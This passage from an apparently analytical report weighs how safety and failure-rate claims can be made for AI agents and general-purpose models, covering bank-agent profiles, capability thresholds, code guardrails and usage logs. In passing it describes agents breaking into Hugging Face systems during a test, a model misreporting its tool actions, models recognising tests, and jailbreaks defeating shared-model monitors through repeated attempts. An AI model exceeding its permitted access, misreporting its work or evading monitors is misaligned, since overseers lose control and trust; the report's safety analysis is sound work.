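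The floors are conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For this agent, they include inventing no facts in a narrative, attempting no prohibited filing or customer contact, and reaching a minimum score for noticing the edge of the domain. If the agent invents even one transaction in a test narrative, the bank cannot issue the Profile, however many alerts the agent sorted correctly.

The claim lasts one month, or until the first material change. Changes that normally void a Profile include a new domain, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, a new owner, and an update to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. An unannounced model update from the supplier could therefore end the claim. The claim also does not hold whenever the agent operates outside its boundary, which gives the bank a reason to build software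 that keeps the agent inside.

### Three levels of evidence

The bank can support the same claim at three levels. At Level 1, a program compiles the Profile from the bank's documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs it. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs and signs the same tests. If the bank's policy gives the alert agent read-only access but its password also allows changes, the Level 1 document should show the conflict, and the Level 2 tests should show what the agent can change.

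A bank can reach different levels for different parts of the boundary, and the overall level is the lowest of them. If an outside assessor has verified the permitted actions but only the bank has vouched for the domain, the Profile counts as Level 1. Hsu and colleagues also allow for a separate benchmark, in which an assessor runs agents from different banks through the same hidden scenarios. This makes results comparable but provides less evidence about any one bank's live system.

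### Whether a Profile contains a failure rate

The four parts of the boundary determine the tests. Testers write scenarios that cover ordinary work, difficult cases, cases just outside the domain, attempts to provoke prohibited actions, broken tools, outdated data and hostile instructions hidden in documents. They repeat runs because the same agent can respond differently to the same task. They report separate results for measures such as task success, consistency, rule compliance, blocked attempts at prohibited actions, and recovery.

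Hsu and colleagues took these measures largely from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures of reliability. Hsu and colleagues refuse to combine the results into a single score, and describe a Profile as a structured claim with evidence and conditions.

Several of the results are rates, such as the share of runs that comply with policy, but they do not yet estimate what customers will experience. The scenarios deliberately include many hard and hostile cases, so a bank that wanted a rate for live use would have to reweight the results by its operational profile. The draft's required contents include no place to record that profile.

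The floors raise a similar question, because "no invented facts" describes only the runs that the testers carried out, and its strength depends on how many there were. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean narratives support a claim of at most one invention in 100. The draft doesn't set a number of runs, and lists how often to repeat a test among its open research questions. If each monthly renewal of the claim needed a full set of fresh tests, a claim of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 new narratives a month, and somebody would have to check every one for invented facts. Hsu and colleagues expect some changes to need only partial retesting, but they have not worked out which.

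Hsu and colleagues also report no Profile of a real deployment. Both of their sample claims are illustrations, and they describe compiling Profiles for working agents as the next step. Their plan has five phases, starting with a check that two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and it allows for stopping if Profiles prove too expensive or nobody finds them useful. They acknowledge that agents change between tests, that test environments leave out some of the complexity of live ones, and that banks and suppliers have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They hope to learn from pilots whether their countermeasures to that incentive are enough. The Profile carefully specifies what a bank would have to state before a failure rate meant anything, but nobody has yet shown that banks can fill it in.

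### The cost of a claim for every use

Tying every claim to a stated use would require a great many claims. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance alone, and each can vary by type of customer, sensitivity of the data, cost of failure and jurisdiction. If each of those four factors had three possible values, there would be 4,212 combinations. At 30,000 trials each, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 for every combination would take more than 126 million trials.

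No bank would deploy all of these combinations, and Hsu and colleagues want banks to write low-effort, partly automated Level 1 Profiles for every agent and keep independent testing for the risky ones. An agent built on a company's shared platform could also inherit evidence about the platform's limits. These measures save effort mostly because describing agents is easier than testing them. A Level 1 Profile involves no trials, so it can't support a failure rate. Evidence about shared components helps somewhat, but Hsu and colleagues still want a separate Profile for each combination, because the setting can change how the components fail.

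Testers could share more of the work by evaluating products task by task, so that many deployers could start from the same result. MLCommons (2025) has a prototype "maturity ladder" on which agent products rise a level by meeting reliability thresholds on one specific task, such as a threshold for keeping within set boundaries. Hsu and colleagues would accept these results as evidence for a Profile, but never as a substitute for one.

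Supporters of the view have a better answer than these economies, which is that more uses mean more work because they bring more ways to fail, and a single claim about the model would hide those failures. The shop's agent looked acceptable on average while it mishandled one account change in 100. So far, the evidence is against newer models becoming reliable enough everywhere for the distinction between uses to stop mattering. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tracks agents over 24 months of development, finds moderate gains in reliability in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. Those categories are broad and the evaluation uses few benchmarks, but the gap is in the direction Khlaaf would expect.

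A product with no stated use, such as a chat window that anyone can ask about anything, is a harder case. Hsu and colleagues discuss a similar one, platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. They describe such a platform's domain as "open by construction" and say that a single Profile for it "would be too broad to bind anything". An agent whose boundaries nobody has specified gets the status U, for unprofiled, and the bank must then fix it, suspend it, or record that it accepts a high risk. By the same reasoning, an open chat product would have no reliability claim.

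Khlaaf could accept that an open chat product with no stated use can't have a safety claim. A car maker who can't say where a car will drive can't make a safety claim either, and that is the car maker's fault. But people already use open chat products, and withholding a claim doesn't make their conversations safer. It also leaves regulators without a failure rate for a product that is on sale.

A developer could partly satisfy this view by naming a few uses of the chat product, such as translation and help with homework, and making a claim for each. Those claims would cover only the conversations that fit a named use, and a chat window that accepts any request doesn't keep the others out, as a Level 3 car does when it refuses to engage in the rain. If the named uses cover 90% of conversations and nobody has tested the rest, the developer cannot claim an overall rate below one failure in 10,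 because all the untested conversations might fail, as with the shop's stray requests.

Habli and colleagues, engineers at York, do not go as far as Khlaaf. They agree that safety depends on context, and they think that claims about general-purpose models are at odds with long-established practice. But their template keeps a separate argument for such models, to be made before anyone knows the application, because some behaviours would be worrying in any use, such as hiding what the model does during testing or undermining human oversight. They say developers should be highly confident that a model does not behave like this, and then assess safety once the context is known. They add that arguments of this kind are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

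A bank that tests its alert agent assumes that the agent will behave the same way on live cases. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents can recognise that they are being tested. If a model can recognise tests, the results in every Profile built on it are in doubt, and describing the use more precisely would not fix this.

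## The view that a general-purpose model must be judged without a domain

Khlaaf would not allow safety claims for a product whose maker cannot say what it is for. The companies that build the most capable models and the European Union instead assess the model itself, however people later use it, and hold its developer responsible for the result.

### Why judge the model itself

The simplest argument for judging a general-purpose model without a domain is that nobody can list its uses. Makers of narrower systems had to decide what each system was for. A company that builds a program to forecast burglaries has to choose which records to train it on, what area each forecast covers, and how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that these decisions produced boundaries that outsiders could,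 in principle, inspect. An officer who opens a chat window to summarise witness statements is using the tool before anyone has asked what it is for, and nobody is required to ask.

A complete list of uses still wouldn't help with a user who wants something that isn't on it. Unlike the weather a car drives in, an attacker deliberately looks for the context in which a model will help him. Suppose a developer restricts help with hacking to authorised security testing. A criminal could claim to have authorisation and paste in a forged letter from the hospital he plans to attack, and his request would then appear to be inside the domain.

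Some dangers also depend little on the setting. A model that can help design a biological weapon has that ability in a homework service as well as in a laboratory. A model that tried to evade human control would be dangerous wherever it ran, including on the developer's own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no deployer had yet put the agents to use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two signs of growing risk, this incident and early evidence about the abilities of the company's next model.

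Developers make a version of this argument too. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and whether they will hold it back. Developers make most of those choices before any bank or shop signs a contract to use the system.

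### Thresholds and duties that follow the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards for models that cross them. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that the model, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied the threshold to Astra.

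The definition does contain a condition, because "the right tools and access" describes a deliberately favourable setting. OpenAI was asking whether Astra can break into systems when conditions suit it, not how often it does so in ordinary use. In the shop's arithmetic, this is a maximum instead of an average, so it requires no operational profile. Testers still have to find the conditions that bring out what a model can do, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such conditions exist.

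Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals separately with pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Misalignment roughly means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that is still undiscovered. It claims that the expected harm from the second kind is low, but admits that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Judging a model without a domain suits pervasive misalignment, because testers could find it in any context unless the model hides it. When misalignment appears only in some contexts, the result depends on which contexts the testers tried.

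Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI that does one task, and that general-purpose models break some of the assumptions behind those tools. The EU's AI Act has separate categories for the two, which Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare in *Catastrophic Liability*. The Act classifies an AI system as "high-risk" mainly because of its intended use, in fields such as employment, education or law enforcement, and a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" because of what it can do. A program that assesses job applicants is therefore high-risk, while the model underneath it may pose a systemic risk even during training.

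Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a count that doesn't depend on the model's purpose. The European Commission can also designate a model using criteria such as its autonomy, the number of tasks it can do without further training, and its market impact, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. However deployers use such a model, its provider must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

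The setting also matters when a developer chooses safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews at three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. During research, the company relies heavily on confinement and trains its frontier models with no live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls around it. At each stage, it asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The restriction on internet access is similar to a condition in a car's operational design domain, although the thresholds apply to the model itself.

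### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at York, distinguish two approaches to safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. "Downstream" safety means assessing a system where it is used, as a car maker does within an operational design domain. "Upstream" safety means assessing the model, mainly through capability tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave.

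They use a humanoid robot to show why the place of use matters. In a care home it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its engineers need to limit the force it can use. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who knew only the robot's abilities could not choose between these controls.

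Upstream tests often measure jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent seem very far from acceptable to a safety engineer, who might aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. They add that whether the rates really are that far from acceptable depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out.

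One reason is that the two figures count different things. A jailbreak rate is successes per attack, while the engineer's target is failures per operation or hour of normal running. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 with a chat product is an attack, that 30% of attacks succeed, and that one success in 100 leads to real harm. Then:

harm rate = 1/10,000 × 0.3 × 1/100 = 0.3 per million conversations

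A rate of 0.3 harmful incidents per million conversations meets a target of one in a million, but if the product handles 100 million conversations a day, it still produces 30 incidents a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the typical incident is an abusive email or a poisoned water supply. The upstream test supplies only the 30% figure.

McDermid and colleagues find a similar gap in Google DeepMind's framework, where one level of protection calls for a safety case that keeps incidents below a prescribed number. They say any number above zero seems highly undesirable for harms this severe. The target makes more sense if an "incident" means that a safeguard was triggered, since several safeguards would then have to fail before anyone came to harm. Three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in a million. But if the same underlying model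 runs all three, one prompt might get past them all, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 100. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues warn that it could affect any scheme in which one AI model guards another.

### A part analysed before its use is known

The car industry has a practice similar to judging a model before anyone knows its use. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, lets a supplier analyse a "safety element out of context", meaning a part whose vehicle the supplier doesn't yet know. The supplier bases the analysis on written assumptions about the vehicle, and the car maker later checks them against the real design. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that, when work is divided this way, someone must confirm that the manufacturer has considered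 everything relevant about the use, and that the supplier has considered everything relevant about how its part will fit into the manufacturer's system.

McDermid and colleagues liken this analysis to a model evaluation, and say from experience that it is difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric cars. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel. It might also have rear-wheel drive, with either one motor on the axle or one per wheel. The same fault can have different effects in each layout. If a motor that drives one wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, but if a single axle motor cuts out, both wheels lose drive together. The supplier has to analyse all the layouts, which McDermid and colleagues say is more complex than analysing one actual car.

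The motor had four layouts, while a language model's uses are open-ended. Because the frameworks leave out most of the context, a deployer also gets no list of assumptions to check. The vehicle precedent supports testing a model before its use is known, but for a car part, the car maker must then complete the analysis.

The York authors sketch how a deployer might take over the work. Developers would report the general ways their models go wrong, such as doing worse on data unlike their training data, and the deployer would turn each one into specific questions. For a driving system moved from France to Germany, the deployer might ask whether the road signs differ, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. The authors call these general categories speculative, and think this analysis would be impossible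 to do by hand at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

### The curse of flexibility

The fullest argument that nobody can write a domain for these models comes from engineers who reject the rest of this view. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, coined the phrase "the curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so its makers can keep adding functions, and the limit becomes what people can understand. In her account, the worst problems start when no one is clear about what a program is for or what it must never do. Makers under commercial pressure then tend to patch the software with another layer instead of redesigning it.

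*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) calls generative AI the epitome of the curse of flexibility, because its makers cannot explain the inner workings of models they expect others to build products on. As with outsourced software, the people who make such a model are removed from the people who understand the job it will be used for.

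*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the curse affects language models. Developers mostly fine-tuned earlier models for specific tasks, but they now build general-purpose models, whose growing list of functions makes it hard to state what a model must do or check that it does it. A common remedy is to have people rank a model's answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer. In one such project, the researchers wrote that they mostly let the hired raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", so even the stage meant to teach the model what it should not do had no written statement of what that was.

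Dobbe accepts this premise but reaches the opposite conclusion to the developers. He holds that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, rules and surroundings, so AI models "cannot be safe in isolation". He would choose simpler systems over general-purpose ones for many safety-critical jobs. He also separates safety from reliability, since a model's error rate can be a poor guide to the danger. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. A face-recognition system that rarely makes mistakes can do grave harm if someone uses it to persecute a group.

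Dobbe also reports Leveson's doubt that probabilities are the best way to express safety. A single low probability can cover many dangerous situations without describing any of them. Leveson instead identifies the states that a system must never enter and designs constraints that keep it out of them. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the narrower argument that even well-run model evaluations are not enough on their own to prevent harm in use.

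### Which rate claims fail

The case for judging a model without a domain mixes two claims. One is that nobody can write a domain for a general-purpose model. The other is that a domain does not protect against a user who wants to leave it.

The claim that nobody can write a domain for a general-purpose model is false if taken literally. "Any text of up to 50 pages, with no attachments and no tools" is a domain, and software can enforce it. But it admits questions about recipes, tax and chest pain, so any failure rate measured across it would depend heavily on the mix of requests. The shop could test each kind of request separately, but that doesn't help when nobody can finish the list of kinds. The defensible version of the claim is that no domain is both wide enough to keep the product general and narrow enough to give its failure rate a stable meaning. This rules out a single rate for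 everything people might ask, but it doesn't apply to a bank or shop that has chosen a few kinds of request and keeps the others out.

Users who want to leave the domain are a problem even if it is perfectly written. Attackers change the operational profile by repeating whatever might work. If each jailbreak attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts succeed at least once 89% of the time. Even if the chance is one in a million, a script that makes a million independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then post the successful prompt online, and other people may need only one attempt each.

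This invalidates any claim that uses a failure rate from ordinary use as a limit on the rate under deliberate misuse. It does not affect rates for honest mistakes, because a customer who wants her own refund has no reason to search for wording that sends it to a stranger. A thief does have a reason, so the shop's figure for refunds does not apply to thieves.

| Rate claim | If nobody can list the uses | If some users want to leave the domain |
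|---|---|---|
| An open chat product makes a dangerous error in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations | Fails, because the mix and the full list of kinds are unknown | Survives for errors that users don't want |
| The shop's agent misdirects at most 1 refund in 10,000 | Unaffected, because the shop chose the kinds of request | Survives for honest customers, fails for thieves |
| A model helps with a weapon in at most 1 in a million conversations | Fails for an open product | Fails for any product that attackers can reach |
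| At most 5% of attempts with a stated set of attacks succeed | Unaffected, because the testers chose the attacks | Survives for those attacks, but not for new ones |

A claim that a model cannot do something at all would avoid both problems, since no wording can extract an ability the model lacks. This explains much of the appeal of capability thresholds, which let a developer rule out a danger without forecasting who will use the model or how. The developer can't make this argument once a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI can't claim that Astra is unable to mount serious cyberattacks, so it has to rely on safeguards, which fail at some rate.

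Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why it is hard to establish a low enough failure rate for the model alone. For them, assurance requires good reasons to believe that failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million demands. By the 3/n rule, supporting that bound by testing alone would take about three million failure-free trials. Engineers usually supplement testing with a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for today's AI. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler systems that engineers understand, and relying on the model as little as possible.

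## The view that agents should be bounded by their permitted actions

Bloomfield and Rushby advise relying on the model as little as possible, which suggests that a deployer can instead let users say anything and limit what the system can do in response. An agent without a payment tool cannot make a payment, whatever anyone types. Similar limits can apply to the passwords it holds, the data it can read, the money it can spend and the time it can run.

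The 25 mph cap on the military base was a limit of this kind because it restricted what the vehicle itself did. An engineer could use it as written. An agent's actions are often just as easy to check. A customer can ask for a refund in many ways, but to pay it the agent has to send the shop's payment system an order number, an amount and a destination. Ordinary software can check all three before the payment is made.

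### Limits on tools, data, money and time

Hsu and colleagues list many such limits among their controls for bank agents. The simplest is to leave a capability out. Others are passwords that expire, access to one customer's file at a time, a second person's approval for large transactions, caps on the size, number and speed of payments, and a budget of steps, time and money for each session.

Caps give a deployer a guarantee that doesn't depend on a failure rate or an operational profile. If the shop caps each refund at €50 and lets its agent pay at most 100 refunds a day, it cannot lose more than €5,000 a day to bad refunds, even if a thief finds wording that works every time. The cap has to cover all conversations together, since a limit of €50 per conversation does little against a thief who opens 10,000 of them. Once the agent has paid 100 refunds, however, honest customers have to wait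 for a member of staff, and a thief could use up the allowance on purpose.

Some limits on an agent's actions depend on circumstances. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such limits as rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The transfer triggers a check that the recipient is a verified family member, and if he isn't, the agent has to ask the user first. In tests on agents that run code, such rules stopped unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases. The rest got through, and the method depends on someone thinking of the right rule. When a language model wrote the rules for agents controlling robots, they caught only about 71% of the hazards.

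### A ceiling on every session

Platforms where staff build their own agents are the hardest case for a claim tied to one stated use, because their domain is "open by construction". At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. A platform at the payments company Stripe connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams keep creating and changing their own agents. Tampering with one entry in the tool catalogue can also cause a fault in every agent at once, and no individual agent's Profile would show it.

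Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any session on the platform can do. No session may exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated approval step. Actions outside a stated set have to be unavailable in software, since a policy against them is not enough. No session may reach data outside its authorised context. A platform needs six properties to support this claim:

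- Software enforces the highest autonomy tier that any agent can have, with a defined approval step for exceptions.
- A closed register lists every skill and tool by version, with standards for admitting new ones.
- The platform works out what each session may do and records it in a log that nobody can alter.
- Technical barriers keep each session to its own data.
- The platform keeps the components behind the Profile under version control.
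- The platform tracks which components depend on which, so that an update voids only the Profiles that rely on the changed part.

A single breach refutes the claim that agents cannot get past their limits, whereas a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 can still be true after one. Testing can therefore disprove the first claim but cannot establish it. If hired attackers run 30,000 sessions and none gets past the limits, the true breach rate could still be one in 10,000 by the 3/n rule. A platform that hosts 100,000 sessions a day would then have about ten breaches a day. Hsu and colleagues rest the claim on the design of the control plane, the software that sets up and supervises the agents, and use hostile testing to look for counterexamples. This is reasonable because engineers can read and analyse a control plane, which they can't yet do with a language model.

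The limit on autonomy is weaker than the limits on actions and data, because software can require a person's approval but can't stop tired reviewers from approving everything.

An agent on the platform inherits the ceiling, and its own Profile adds whatever is specific to that agent. An independent assessor can check the platform once for thousands of agents, which removes much of the work of testing each one. But a single breach of the ceiling voids the Profiles of all those agents. Hsu and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to run hostile tests across so many agents. They also say the Baseline Profile covers "containment only". A platform could therefore meet all six conditions even if its agents wrote useless reports.

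### Rules in code instead of in the prompt

Deployers often put an agent's limits in its system prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many of those limits ordinary code could enforce. They call such code a symbolic guardrail. The alternative, a neural guardrail, is usually a second AI model that judges the first one's actions, and it can make mistakes.

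Of an initial set of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and another 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. An engineer can write "no refunds for flights already flown" only because she knows that the agent handles air tickets, so limits on actions may not make a stated use unnecessary.

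Hong and colleagues then went through the rules of three benchmarks, for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. The share was 94% for the car assistant and 60% for medical records. The medical figure is the weakest evidence, because that benchmark had no safety rules of its own and language models wrote them for the study. All but five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

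Finally, they ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with the enforceable rules also in code. An AI model played the user.

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule (prompt only) | Tasks completed (prompt only) | Tasks completed (with code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20%, and 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
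| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcing the rules in code cut violations to zero, but only because the code blocks exactly the actions that the study counts as violations. It is more informative that the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. The airline gains could be due to chance, as there were only 50 tasks, but the other two gains in the table are probably real. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the rule, and can then try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. The checks mattered most under attack. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, it broke a rule in 62% of tasks without the checks.

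Code could not enforce the other 26% of requirements. These covered tone, inventing facts, following steps in order, and matters of judgement, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. Hong and colleagues point out that a deployer can replace some of these with cruder rules, such as blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule perfectly, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

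### Simple guards and micro-ODDs

A guard needs enough information about the world to determine when to intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Engineers can establish that both systems work, so they needn't trust the AI that flies the aircraft.

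A self-driving car is harder to guard because its safety depends on what is around it. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have been wrong too.

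Agents present both kinds of problem. A simple program can read the amount of a refund, just as it can read the aircraft's position. Checking whether the customer's parcel failed to arrive is more like recognizing the pedestrian, because it requires interpreting evidence. If the guard uses a language model to do that, the model may make the same mistake as the agent.

Simple guards also tend to be crude. A car's emergency system may brake hard for an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each designed for a small set of circumstances that they call a micro-ODD. In traffic, one guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, another might use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. A separate detector identifies the circumstances and selects the guard. That detector has to be reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby think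 its task is simple enough that it might not need AI.

They propose this for vehicles and similar machines, but a shop could do something like it. A refund to the original card for a recent order might need only a check on the amount, while a refund to a new card might need a code sent to the customer's phone. The detector would read the order record and the requested destination and could ignore the conversation. This avoids having to define a domain by subject, which is difficult, at least for actions that leave a clear record.

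Deployers can also change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an autonomous shuttle on an isolated track doesn't need sophisticated AI to detect other traffic. Similarly, a shop that refunds only the original card doesn't need to judge whether a new card is genuine.

### Adding up three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) proposes three kinds of check in sequence and a way to calculate their combined reliability. It is a position paper with no experiments, and its probabilities are illustrative.

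Its version of an operational design domain is a certified subset of all possible states of the world. Three of its five dimensions are close to those used for cars: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and circumstances such as the time of day. The other two are governance, such as who has authorised what, and social context, such as privacy. Software would estimate the current state and give a yes-or-no answer on whether it falls within this subset.

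Suppose a caregiver tells a robot to check on the residents of Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything, and rejects a plan to enter during rest periods. The operational layer checks the state of the building and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls movement, for example by stopping the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, under which its guarantee holds with some probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

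The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With the paper's figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the result is at least 0.77, because the layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time and, in the worst case, these failures never overlap and add up to 23%. A deployer who knows each layer's success rate on the cases that earlier layers have passed can multiply these rates to get an exact figure. If the later two layers do better on those cases, at 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857.

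Each of these layers checks something the others can't, so the system fails if any one of them does. Adding such layers therefore doesn't reduce the failure rate the way adding independent safeguards against jailbreaks can, because any one of those safeguards can stop an attack. Claiming one failure in 10,000 for the whole system from the separate rates alone requires each layer to fail at most about once in 30,000. Showing that would take about 90,000 trials per layer without a failure.

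Even that count assumes independent trials. In the paper, Bensalem and colleagues say this assumption fails for language-model agents because each step depends on the earlier context. They also warn that layers sharing one model could fail together, and that any change to the model would require new probability estimates. They describe suitable statistical methods as an open problem. As with the platform ceiling, the result would not measure how well the agent does its job, and a system that blocked every action would count as safe.

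### Harm through permitted actions

Every agent that talks to people is permitted at least to reply. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which in 2024 had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. Removing a payment tool would not have prevented this, because the harm came from what the chatbot wrote. A chat product with no tools can only reply, so limiting tools does not help support a claim that the product gives dangerous medical advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000.

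Replies can also leak data. Hsu and colleagues rank reading as the least consequential class of action, but exclude data theft from that ranking and say access to sensitive data can raise the risk considerably. An agent that can read every customer's file and answer any customer can disclose one customer's address to another. The action view does offer a remedy here. If the agent can see only the logged-in customer's file, the deployer can rule out that leak without predicting what anyone will ask.

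A wrong but authorised refund is harder to prevent. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, and the agent accepts the claim. The order is real, the amount is below the cap and the money goes to the original card, so the refund passes every check.

Some tools permit so much that a deployer learns very little from a list of them. An agent whose only listed tool runs any command on a computer can delete files, send data or install other tools. Agents sometimes exceed the limits their developers intended, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and a tool like this gives them more ways to do it. Agents can also combine their permitted actions. One may retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, though none could do the whole job alone. Hsu and colleagues therefore want banks to test such a group as one system.

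If the shop's software makes an action impossible, the shop can claim that the action never happens, whether the customer is honest or a thief, without giving a failure rate for the model. The evidence for this claim comes from examining the software. The claim is much stronger than testing the model could support, but a single faulty check in the software or overlooked tool would make it false.

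The shop still needs a failure rate for permitted actions, but it can also limit the damage. With the €50 cap, the 1.9 wrong refunds it expects in 100,000 requests would cost at most €95. That estimate depends on the mix of requests and how many customers are lying, while the limit of €5,000 a day applies regardless.

The shop has no software barrier against harmful replies and no natural cap on them, since bad advice has no amount to limit. A second model can screen the replies but will miss some. Any claim about the harmful replies that get through has to be a rate, and that rate depends on what customers ask.

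## The view that the rate should follow measured use

The shop can learn from its logs what its customers ask. It can then state how often the agent gives a harmful reply for that mix of questions, without deciding beforehand what customers may ask.

A car maker writes the operational design domain before testing the vehicle against it. Under this view, an AI company instead puts the system into use, samples what people do with it, estimates the operational profile from the sample, and states a rate for that mix of uses and that period. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI that would support such a claim. Between 12 and 26 March 2026, GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, in ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI learn from their data. Khlaaf would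 allow no safety claim for an open chat product. This claim is narrow and already old, but a regulator can still learn something from it about a product on sale.

### Counting what people ask

Chat logs are private, and there are far too many for people to read, so developers use AI models to read them. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, which does this. A model writes a short description of each conversation, covering details such as the user's request, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like this, another model then scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio also discards small clusters, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations.

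OpenAI's economists started from a fixed list of topics instead. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards. Software removed personal information, and models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read any of them. In the resulting rough operational profile, practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up 4.2% of messages and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

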